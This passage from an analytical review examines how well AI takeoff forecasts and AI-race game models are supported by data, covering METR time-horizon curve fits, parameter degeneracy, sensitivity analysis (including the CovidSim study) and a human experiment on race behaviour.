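Reports of faster research come closer to what takeoff models need. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2. Cunningham and colleagues use the higher number in a rough test of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate how much each extra point would have to add to research productivity:

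1 / (return to research × 6.5) = 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%.

The 6.5 represents how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The return to research, which has the same role as r, is set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be 4.4% per point.

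The test seems to show that the feedback is still too weak, but the result depends on r, which is uncertain. If r is 1.89, the paper-count estimate for language models, the threshold drops to about 8% and the fourfold figure would pass. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points probably added more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

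### Experiments that could supply the missing numbers

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments. One would give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If the improvements do carry over, a shortage of computing power matters less, because an automated workforce could learn a lot from small experiments.

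Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both the labour and the computing power that research teams receive. If doubling labour alone barely sped a team up, but doubling both nearly doubled its progress, computing power would be a bottleneck and models should use the lower values of r. Such an experiment is expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest version is a survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. That would replace a borrowed number with one based on managers' estimates, which is only a modest improvement.

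Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question. They note that testing ideas at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading AI system, so only a few companies could do it. Even a well-run experiment that doubles a team's labour reveals little about what happens when labour grows a thousandfold.

### The race game has almost no measured numbers

In the race model of Han and colleagues, the values for the cost of safety, the gain from each step, the prize and the speed of unsafe work were chosen for convenience. The model is run with a range of values for the risk of disaster and the chance of detection. Some numbers in other race models have slightly better sources. Roussel and colleagues use an elicited value for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han compared strengths of selection with the behaviour of volunteers in an experiment, so that number is at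 least an estimate from a comparable setting.

Some of the gaps could be filled. A company could record how many days its safety tests add to each release, which would give a rough figure for the speed advantage of skipping them. The risk of disaster is harder to estimate because no disaster of that kind has happened yet.

Han and colleagues say in their defence that data on the AI race are hard to get. A similar defence of agent-based models in general is that they are "what if" explorations of different assumptions, although Windrum and colleagues doubt that most agent-based economists would accept that description of their work. The defence is good for any conclusion that holds whatever the missing numbers are.

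The race model has at least one such conclusion. In a short race, where the prize outweighs everything else, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster depend only on the speed advantage s:

- Developers as a group earn more from safety when the risk is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones, in an evenly split population, when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is higher than the first for every s above 1, so there is always a range of risks in which developers would all be better off with safety but imitation leads them away from it. This conflict follows from the model without any data. Similarly, in the takeoff equation, growth accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the starting speed.

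The range moves up as s increases, from 9–70% at s = 1.1 to 33–78% at s = 1.5 and 67–89% at s = 3. Suppose a regulator knew that the risk was 20%. A rule enforcing safety would raise developers' average payoff if skipping safety made them 1.1 times as fast, but lower it if skipping safety made them 1.5 times as fast. The regulator would have to measure the speed advantage before using the model to support either decision.

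## Asking whether the data could tell rival models apart

A model's conclusion can be uncertain even when a parameter has a good source, because other values or a different model may fit the same data just as well. To check for this, the reviewer writes down at least one rival model that would lead to a different decision, fits both models to the same data, and compares their forecasts. If both fit equally well but their forecasts differ, the reviewer cannot use that data to choose between them.

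### Familiar patterns are easy to match

Modellers often defend a simulation by showing that it reproduces stylized facts, meaning broad statistical patterns found in real data. In finance, the usual examples are that turbulent days cluster together and that very large price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, point out that a wide variety of simulated markets reproduce such patterns. Matching them is therefore little help in choosing between models. Modellers have also often adjusted the parameters by hand until the patterns appeared, which makes a match even less informative.

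Platt and Gebbie examined a model with slow traders, who follow either recent price trends or an estimate of a share's true value, and fast traders, who trade when the price has just moved sharply. With the original settings, the slow traders typically ordered less than one share, and most of the fast traders' orders were zero. Platt and Gebbie fixed the zeros but left the tiny orders alone because the tiny orders didn't affect the simulated prices. For the same reason, nobody could have found the tiny orders by studying price patterns.

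The repaired model still reproduced the known patterns. But when Platt and Gebbie fitted it to real trades in a share listed in Johannesburg, quite different parameter values fitted about equally well, so the data could not determine the parameters, a problem statisticians call parameter degeneracy.

A reviewer can look for degeneracy without real data by running the model with known parameter values and trying to recover them from the output. Ernesto Carrella did this for 41 simulation models with nine estimation methods in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021). In half of the agent-based models, the methods could not recover all the parameters.

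Algebra alone shows that different parameter values in the takeoff equation can produce the same curve. Once AI does all the research, growth depends only on the starting growth rate and on e, which is λ − β. Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which gives an e of 0.39, but values of 1 and 0.61 give the same e. With the same starting growth rate, both pairs produce identical curves that blow up after 16.7 months, although the returns ratio r is 1.386 for the first pair and 1.64 for the second. No record of software quality, however long or precise, could tell the pairs apart, but a record of research labour could if it came from a period when labour and software quality did not rise in step.

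### Asking more of the data

*Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) recommends testing a model against several patterns at once, drawn from different levels, such as individual behaviour and the history of the whole population. Each pattern may be weak evidence by itself. But if a wrong model had a one-in-three chance of matching each of five unrelated patterns, its chance of matching all five would be 1 in 243.

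One example compares three rules for how trout choose where to feed. Researchers tested the rules against six patterns seen in real trout, and only one rule reproduced all six. Under that rule, a fish weighs food against danger over the period ahead, instead of considering only its growth or its safety today.

The patterns do have to be unrelated. Rising benchmark scores, longer time horizons and falling costs largely reflect the same progress in AI, so a takeoff model that matches all three has not passed three separate tests.

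Out-of-sample tests can also help separate rival models. An extra parameter never worsens the best fit to the data used for fitting, but it often worsens predictions of the held-out data. The comparison is fair only if every model is fitted and tested the same way. In 2025 the blog post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* reported that a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, described METR's time horizons better than an exponential. A reader then fitted an exponential by the post's procedure and got a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola. The post's author accepted the correction.

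In *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, Guerini and Moneta (2017) compare causal links as well as patterns. They estimate statistically which quantities drive which in the real data and in the simulated data, then check how far the results agree. In AI, capability and research effort have both risen quickly. A takeoff model attributes part of this to AI speeding up its own development, but rising investment could have driven both. The two explanations might produce identical curves, but a fall in investment would have different effects under each. The method needs long series of measurements, and AI has only a few years of them.

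### Two curves through eleven points

Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on how a short record continues. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 time horizons, at an 80% success rate, that METR had published by mid-2025. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit is negligible. If t is the number of years since early 2025, the time horizon in minutes on the first curve is

H = 9.5 × (1 − t/4.6)^(−7.9).

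This is the accelerating curve from AI 2027, with each doubling taking 8.38% less time than the one before. The other curve is

H = 9.5 × 2^(0.1t² + 2.17t).

In this model, the horizon's growth rate starts at 2.17 doublings a year and rises by 0.2 every year, but the horizon never becomes infinite.

| Years from the start | Each doubling 8.38% shorter | Doublings a year rise by 0.2 annually |
|---|---|---|
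| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| 5 | infinite since year 4.6 | 1,650 hours |

Both curves are "superexponential", so evidence that growth is accelerating doesn't favour either one. Anyone arguing for the first curve has to explain why each doubling should take a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

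The dates differ less than the horizons do. The curves reach Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder (250 hours) after 2.8 and 4.1 years, and Lifland's (20,000 hours) after 3.6 and 6.1 years. These figures exclude the extra help that AI gives to research. The choice of curve therefore moves the forecast by 1.3 to 2.5 years, and the data cannot show which curve is right. That difference matters a great deal to a claim about 2027, but much less to a claim that superhuman coders will arrive within ten years.

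### What newer measurements add

METR has tested many more AI models since then. *Reevaluating AI 2027* lists METR's 80% time horizons up to April 2026. The table compares three of them with titotal's curves, with January 2025 as the start.

| AI model | Measured | Each doubling 8.38% shorter | Doublings a year rise by 0.2 annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
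| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | 90 minutes | 89 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | 186 minutes | 121 minutes | 71 minutes |

The levels seem to favour the curve that reaches infinity, but growth since o3 is a fairer comparison, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime and o3 was already at about twice the height of both curves. Between o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the horizon tripled, while the curves predict growth of 5.7 and 3.9 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, seven weeks later, growth since o3 reached 6.2 times, between the 7.6 and 4.8 times that the curves predict. *Reevaluating AI 2027* argues that progress had slowed after o3, but including Claude Mythos Preview makes that argument much weaker.

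In April 2026 the two curves were still only a factor of 1.7 apart, a gap too small for the measurements to detect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting success rates raise the 80% horizon of recent AI models by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. The trend also depends on the tasks, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with the new tasks and 165 days with the old ones.

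*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the newer data with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together. Four growth curves fitted the data equally well. On average, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of 125 years in July 2032 with steady exponential growth, in December 2029 with quadratic acceleration, and in June 2030 with a flexible power law. With the fourth curve, which levels off, AI almost never reaches that horizon.

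The analysis also tried a curve with an explicit singularity date. The range of plausible dates was almost the same after fitting as the range the author had put in, so the data contained almost no information about the date. Any reviewer can make this comparison for any parameter. The analysis treats the human completion times as exact, so its ranges are too narrow. Thomas Kwa, whose simpler timelines model appears earlier, objected that measurements going back to 2019 might rule out some of the shapes. The author then added those measurements, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

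The record can still help tell some models apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data, scored their predictions mainly over the following six months, and repeated this as the record grew. On three of four measures of capability, including the METR time horizon, a single steady trend since 2023 (a straight line for test scores, an exponential for the time horizon) predicted worse than faster-growing alternatives. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

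A pair of steady trends best predicted the three accelerating measures, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for the rest. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data support some speed-up but don't show which kind, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. If reasoning models brought a one-time speed-up, growth could now be steady again, but if the acceleration continues, it could lead to a takeoff.

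The choice of measure also affects the shape of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with people's success rate at each task length instead of a fixed rate, since people also fail more often on long tasks. By that measure, AI might have an infinite horizon around 2026 or 2027 even if METR's measure kept growing exponentially.

Waiting for more data should help, since titotal's curves differ by a factor of 3.4 after two years and 25 after three. But at about the same point, METR runs out of tasks long enough to measure the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. A statistician who works with METR says that people have completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and that the other lengths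 are estimates. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests that METR may be unable to tell whether a horizon exceeds 200 hours, the kind of measurement needed to tell the curves apart.

In a related test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task an AI can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the available tasks, so the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end exceeds the 7 minutes that the same researchers had forecast for 2028, but either a one-time jump or continuing acceleration could explain the result.

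The AI Futures Project now concedes much of this. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the disagreement over accelerating time horizons among the "huge weaknesses" of its earlier method, because that disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

### How soon an ideal observer could detect an explosion

Even with better measurements, it would take time to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how long, using a version of the takeoff equation where progress comes as separate ideas. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage, and the wait for the next one is random. The average wait stays the same if growth is steadily exponential, but gets a little shorter with each idea in an explosion. An observer times the first n waits and then decides which case it is, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

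Let L be the amount by which each idea raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. When L is small, the number of ideas needed is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × L^(−2/3),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. After k ideas, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by k × L. The evidence in each wait grows with the square of that rise, so the total over n waits grows roughly as n³L². A reliable decision needs a fixed total, which makes n proportional to L^(−2/3). If L is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many ideas.

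Suppose each idea improves the software by 10% and e is 0.39. Then L is 0.39 × ln(1.1), or 0.0372, and the formula gives about 29 ideas. The exact minimum is 30. If the software starts out improving at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the first idea takes 19 days on average and the thirtieth arrives after 11.4 months. The expected time to the blow-up is 17.0 months, so two-thirds of that time has passed before the observer can decide. By then ideas are arriving about three times as fast as at the start, and the software is 17 times as good.

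| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Expected months before the decision | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Smaller ideas give earlier warning because the observer sees more of them. But nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, since nothing in the data corresponds directly to the size of an "idea".

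This observer also has advantages that real ones lack:

- The observer knows the starting rate of ideas. Without it, Li and colleagues expect the number needed to rise by a factor of about 1.59, though they have not proved this. In the 10% case that would mean about 45 ideas and 14 months, with three months left.
- The observer knows exactly how large L would be in an explosion. If L could be any positive number, no fixed number of ideas would be enough, because a very slow acceleration looks just like steady growth.
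- Any acceleration begins when the record does. Real observers would have to detect a change that starts at an unknown date.
- The observer decides only once. Anyone who checks after every new idea has more chances of a false alarm and so needs stronger evidence each time.
- The observer sees every real improvement as soon as it arrives. People outside a company see occasional releases and papers, some of them wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

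The calculation covers only evidence from the timing of ideas. A company might detect an explosion sooner by directly measuring how much its AI speeds up research, for example with the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose. An outside monitor who relies on a graph of past progress would probably detect it late.

### What would count against a race model

The usual evidence for race models is that AI developers hurry. Nearly every race model predicts this, but so do explanations without a race, such as pressure from impatient customers or investors who want revenue. Suppose someone gives a race model a 50% chance of being right. If shortened tests are 90% likely under the model and 80% likely under the alternatives, seeing them raises that chance only to 53%.

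The race model of Han and colleagues can fit almost any outcome, because nobody has measured the risk of disaster. It can explain a reckless industry by assuming a low risk and a careful industry by assuming a high one. The industry's behaviour can count against the model only after someone has used other evidence to estimate both the risk and the speed gained by skipping safety.

Modellers should therefore say in advance what they would accept as evidence against each part of a race model. The table suggests some candidates.

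| Claim in a race model | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Competition makes developers cut safety | Companies cut tests just as much on products with no close rival |
| Developers copy more successful rivals | Companies copy unsuccessful rivals just as often |
| Developers respond to a rival's last move | Testing does not change after a rival tightens or relaxes its own |
| Short races are more dangerous than long ones | Companies test as little where they expect decades of competition |
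| Developers who know they are level take the least care | Testing periods do not shorten as rivals' published scores converge |

These observations are more informative than haste, but most of them have other explanations too. For example, a product with a close rival probably also has more customers waiting for it. A surprise launch by a competitor would be a better test, because the company has already planned its safety tests by then. A reviewer could compare planned and actual testing times for the product that now has a rival and for the company's other products. Suppose a cut in testing time for only the product with the new rival is 60% likely if a race model is right and 10% likely if the alternatives are. Seeing that cut would then raise the probability that the race model is right from 50% to 86%. Companies already have these schedules, and a regulator could ask for them.

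## Changing the assumptions to see which results survive

When there isn't enough data to tell which inputs or which model is right, a reviewer can still use sensitivity analysis to find out whether the choice matters. The missing data isn't needed for a conclusion that holds under every plausible assumption. If changing an assumption reverses the conclusion, the reviewer knows which measurement to ask for.

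### One input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and leave the rest alone. For example, a small model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a leading company's programmers, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. It assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

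| Input changed | New value | Where the new value comes from | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| Uplift today | 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's surveys | 15 |
| Uplift needed | 32 | Median in the full AI Futures Model | 25 |

Today's uplift matters most, so measuring it better would improve this forecast more than further argument about the finish line.

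But some of these changes make little sense alone. The doubling time relies on surveys in which the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the true uplift is only 1.04, those surveys are badly wrong and the doubling time probably is too, so a reviewer who changes the uplift should also change the doubling time.

### Inputs that matter only in combination

Changing one input at a time can also miss an effect completely. In the takeoff equation, growth blows up only if λ (the returns to research labour) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). Suppose a modeller starts with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1.0, but thinks a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.8 are just as likely. With the usual starting growth of 15.4% a month, the four combinations give these results.

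| | β = 1.0 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | No blow-up | No blow-up |
| λ = 0.9 | No blow-up | Blow-up after about 65 months |

Changing either input alone from the modeller's starting values doesn't cause a blow-up, so both inputs seem irrelevant. If the modeller had started with both inputs changed, reversing either change would have prevented the blow-up, and both inputs would have seemed decisive.

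Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs at once across their whole ranges. It then divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. The share that comes from one input acting alone is called that input's first-order Sobol index.

In the example, a blow-up counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0. One of the four equally likely combinations blows up, so the variance of the outcome is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The average outcome is 0 when λ is 0.7 and 1/2 when λ is 0.9, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The index for λ is therefore 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3, and the same calculation gives 1/3 for β. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

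These shares depend on the range chosen for each input. An input with a very narrow range gets a small share even if the model responds strongly to it, so an overconfident modeller can make an important input look unimportant. Global analysis also needs many runs. Trying every combination of three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs.

### How researchers tested CovidSim

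In March 2020 the UK government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, when it decided to suppress COVID-19. The program simulates individual people who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs. The COVID-19 runs did not use many of them, such as those for vaccination.

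With advice from the Imperial team, they examined 60 inputs and narrowed these to 19 through exploratory runs. They gave each input a range based on data or expert judgment and treated every value within it as equally likely. To avoid a billion runs, their method started with one value per input and added values only where the input affected the result. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both combined school and university closures, isolation of cases, household quarantine and social distancing, but differed in how fast the virus spread and how many intensive-care cases triggered restrictions.

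Three inputs produced much of the uncertainty about deaths: how well social distancing worked, how long it took to isolate a case, and the latent period between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Their separate effects accounted for about 50% of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67% in the other. Interactions among all 19 inputs accounted for no more than 10–20%. The latent period was the most influential input only briefly at the start, so the ranking of inputs depends on the date being forecast.

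The simulation also amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. The standard deviation of an input averaged 19.5% of its mean, but that of the predicted deaths averaged 61% of the mean in the stricter scenario and 39% in the other, which is 3.13 and 1.99 times as large. Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged about twice that, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many.

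Even these wide distributions did not cover the actual deaths well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, and the real one must have started earlier than the original report assumed. Edeling and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about parameter values, about the model's structure (such as missing processes), and about the scenario in which the model is run. They varied the parameter values and tried two scenarios but did not change the structure, and a published range covers only the kinds of uncertainty that someone has varied.

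The original report did not claim to predict deaths in the coming months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once. The analysis did not test that message, because both scenarios used the same four measures.

### The inputs behind takeoff dates

According to Thomas Kwa of METR, changing the "doubling difficulty growth factor" can move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If the factor is 1, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes less than the one before.

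How much this factor matters depends on the other inputs. In the earlier AI 2027 model, switching from doublings that each take 10% less time than the last to doublings that all take the same time delayed the result by 16 months if a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 250 hours, but by 36 months if it needed 20,000 hours. Similarly, in the newer model, Kokotajlo found that a steady exponential caused a five-year delay, which shrinks to about one year with faster doublings. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo was also unsure about holding everything else fixed, because someone who expects steady growth may have a different idea of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The 21-year span is therefore the effect of one input and doesn't measure how likely any date within it is.

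Kwa's simpler model has no such factor. Kwa varied each of its inputs in turn while drawing the others at random, and found that β and v most affect the date when AI can do 99% of AI research. v measures how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. The middle of Kwa's range for automation in January 2026 is 37.5%. Getting from there to 99% requires effective compute to grow about 2,000-fold at the highest v Kwa considers and about 2 billion-fold at the lowest. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that takes three years at the highest v and more than eight at the lowest.

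A β as high as 0.9 still gives a date of 2034, and slow automation alone delays the date to 2036 only near the end of its range. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need both a high β and slow automation, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because Kwa assumes both grow quickly. On the way to 99% automation, labour per remaining task grows roughly threefold a year and computing power a little over twofold, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. But if software alone drives progress, computing power stays fixed, and the relative importance of the two can determine whether there is an explosion at all.

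### Changing the equations

When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model in December 2025, the predicted date for a superhuman coder, using median inputs, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| A smaller boost from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
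| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Adding the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to how the model represents research, including the effect of a bug, and one came from new parameter estimates. Random sampling in the old model couldn't have revealed this, because every run used the same equations. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

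In August 2026 the group tested a different structural change, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue in turn to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. All three measures gave similar dates. This is some evidence that the forecast does not depend on time horizons, but the rest of the model stayed the same and the same people chose the inputs. Lifland had also seen the small uplift model's results before choosing values for the full model. After adjustments by hand, the three forecasters' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, so the forecast still depends heavily on whose judgment is used.

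After a forecast misses, it can be hard to tell whether the inputs or the equations were at fault. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given this less than a 4% chance. They considered both kinds of error but reached no firm conclusion.

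They also made a new forecast using only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the equations are right, but otherwise the remaining runs may match by accident and be a poor guide to what comes next.

### A delay that removes the singularity

The proof by Li and colleagues that any fixed deployment delay prevents a blow-up also covers the version of the takeoff equation in which improvements arrive as separate ideas at random times. If deployment takes a time D, ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to

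A(now)^(−β) × A(D months ago)^λ,

where A is the quality of the software. Finding new ideas gets harder as today's software improves, but the research workforce still runs on software from D months ago.

We can see why A never becomes infinite by dividing time into periods of length D. During each period, the workforce uses only software that existed when the period began. Since software never gets worse, the arrival rate can't rise above a fixed multiple of A^(λ − β), with A measured at the start of the period. At that rate, only a finite number of ideas can arrive in D months, so A is still finite when the next period begins. The same argument applies to every later period. Without a delay there is no such limit, and the waits between ideas can shrink so fast that infinitely many ideas arrive by a definite date.

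The delay matters well before that date. In the smooth version of the equation, one set of values gave a blow-up after 16.7 months. With the same values, a three-month delay, and labour fixed at its starting level for the first three months, A has grown only about tenfold by then.

But a delay of one day would also keep the equation from reaching infinity, and growth could still become too fast for anyone to respond. The result requires the delay to apply to all research labour. If even a small share benefited from improvements immediately, that share would eventually be enough to bring back the blow-up. This seems realistic, since a company can give its AI agents a better tool within hours, while a new model takes months to train. Whether the equation reaches infinity therefore depends on a detail that few people would think to report. Growth accelerates either way, as long as r is above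 1.

The AI Futures Project has since added the training of new models to its own simulation, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of the runs, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that is better than human experts in nearly every field. This allows for unknown steps that have to happen in order.

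### Speed and prizes in the race game

In Fernández Domingos and Han's two-player race game, a developer that always plays Unsafe wins the whole prize against one that always plays Safe, whether it is 1% or 200% faster. Changing only the distance an Unsafe move covers does not alter any payoff between these two strategies, as long as Unsafe remains faster than Safe.

Speed also affects how the developers split the benefit of each round. The table includes this effect and shows the maximum risk of disaster at which each change in the game occurs.

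| Setting | Two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones above | All-Safe is stable above | All-Unsafe is stable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1.5 times as fast, prize of 100 | 13.2% | 51.5% | 92.1% |
| 1.01 times as fast | 13.2% | 50.0% | 86.9% |
| 3 times as fast | 13.2% | 53.5% | 100% |
| Prize of 50 | 20.9% | 52.5% | 87.4% |

Halving the prize moves the risk threshold for a stable all-Safe population by only one percentage point. When everyone is Safe, each developer expects half the prize, and one that switches to Unsafe gets all of it if it escapes disaster. As long as the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, switching therefore stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 50%, whatever the prize's exact size. The risk at which mutual safety gives a higher payoff is less robust, rising from 13% to 21%.

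Changing the winning rule matters far more than changing either number. Suppose luck plays a part, and a developer that is 1% faster wins 55% of the time instead of always. If disaster still strikes only winners, all-Safe becomes stable above a risk of 22% instead of 50%. A paper could vary speed and prize across huge ranges and report that its result is robust, even though the result depends on giving the whole prize to the leading developer, however small its lead.

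### Who competes with whom

Another structural assumption is that any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption by placing developers on networks, where each races only against those it is connected to. The paper uses the larger race model of Han and colleagues and keeps the always-Safe and always-Unsafe strategies.

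On a square grid, the results barely differed from those for a fully mixed population, whether everyone had four neighbours or eight. On "scale-free" networks, where most developers have a few connections and a few have very many, unsafe development became less common at almost all settings, especially when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another. In short races, this considerably narrowed the gap between what imitation produces and what is best for developers as a group. That gap was the reason for regulation in the original model.

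The likely explanation is that others copy the well-connected developers, which earn money in many races at once. In a short race with a 60% risk of disaster, where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, an Unsafe developer surrounded by Safe ones earns about 60 a round from each race, but this falls to 30 once its neighbours copy it. A Safe developer whose neighbours copy it earns 50.

When the risk is low, however, developers as a group earn more from unsafe work, so a network that discourages it makes them worse off by the model's own standard. The networks contain 100 to 1,024 developers, each connected to four others on average. The few companies that build the most advanced AI nearly all compete with one another, so the fully mixed population may describe them better. The network result is more relevant to the wider industry, where many small firms deal with a few large ones.

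Cimpeanu and colleagues list every value they tried, which makes gaps easy to find. Their use of a single prize matters little, because they varied the length of the race from 100 steps to a million and so changed the prize per step. Their use of only one strength of selection, 1, is a more serious gap. At that strength, a developer almost always copies a rival that earns even five more per round, and real companies may respond much less to such differences.

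### What to ask for when a paper reports one setting

If a paper gives results for only one setting, a reader should ask its authors for:

- the result at both ends of each input's plausible range, and the source of that range
- the result when the most influential inputs change together, in combinations that make sense
- the smallest change that reverses the conclusion
- at least one run with a different structure, such as a race with luck in it or a takeoff with a deployment delay
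- any settings the authors tried and left out

Thousands of random draws leave some of these questions unanswered. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 draws from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, then repeats them with a more aggressive assumption about the computing power needed to automate every task. It calls its own analysis of which inputs matter "superficial", but it lets readers enter their own values and look for the point where a conclusion changes.

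If the authors can't supply any of this and the code isn't public, the single result shows only that an outcome is possible under the stated assumptions, not whether it is likely or when it would happen.

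## Comparing simulated decision-makers with real ones

No AI race has finished, so nobody can check a race model's predicted outcome against a real one. But every race model also makes assumptions about how the racers decide, and researchers can test these by putting people in the same position and observing what they do. A reviewer with such data should compare the simulated racers with people on how often they take the risky option, what they respond to, and how much they differ from one another. A model can match people's average behavior and still be wrong about what influences their choices, in which case it will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a new rule.

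### An experiment with 340 people

Fernández Domingos and Han compared simulated decision-makers with real ones using the two-player game described earlier, in which Unsafe work is faster but exposes the winner to a risk of losing everything. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a paid research website, and 340 finished. After passing a comprehension test, each played one race against a stranger, as a company competing for "technological supremacy". The screen showed previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Participants got £2 for taking part, and the prize for winning the race was worth another £2.

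Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk of disaster was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often those people played Unsafe.

The experiment supported neither hypothesis. Participants' choice of gamble did not predict how they played. From round 2 on, they played Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of maximum risk, but a true difference of much more than ten percentage points would be hard to reconcile with these results. The groups also differed less in the risk they faced than the maximums suggest, because risk grows with the share of rounds played Unsafe. A typical winner faced a risk of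 about 33% in the 60% group and 51% in the 90% group.

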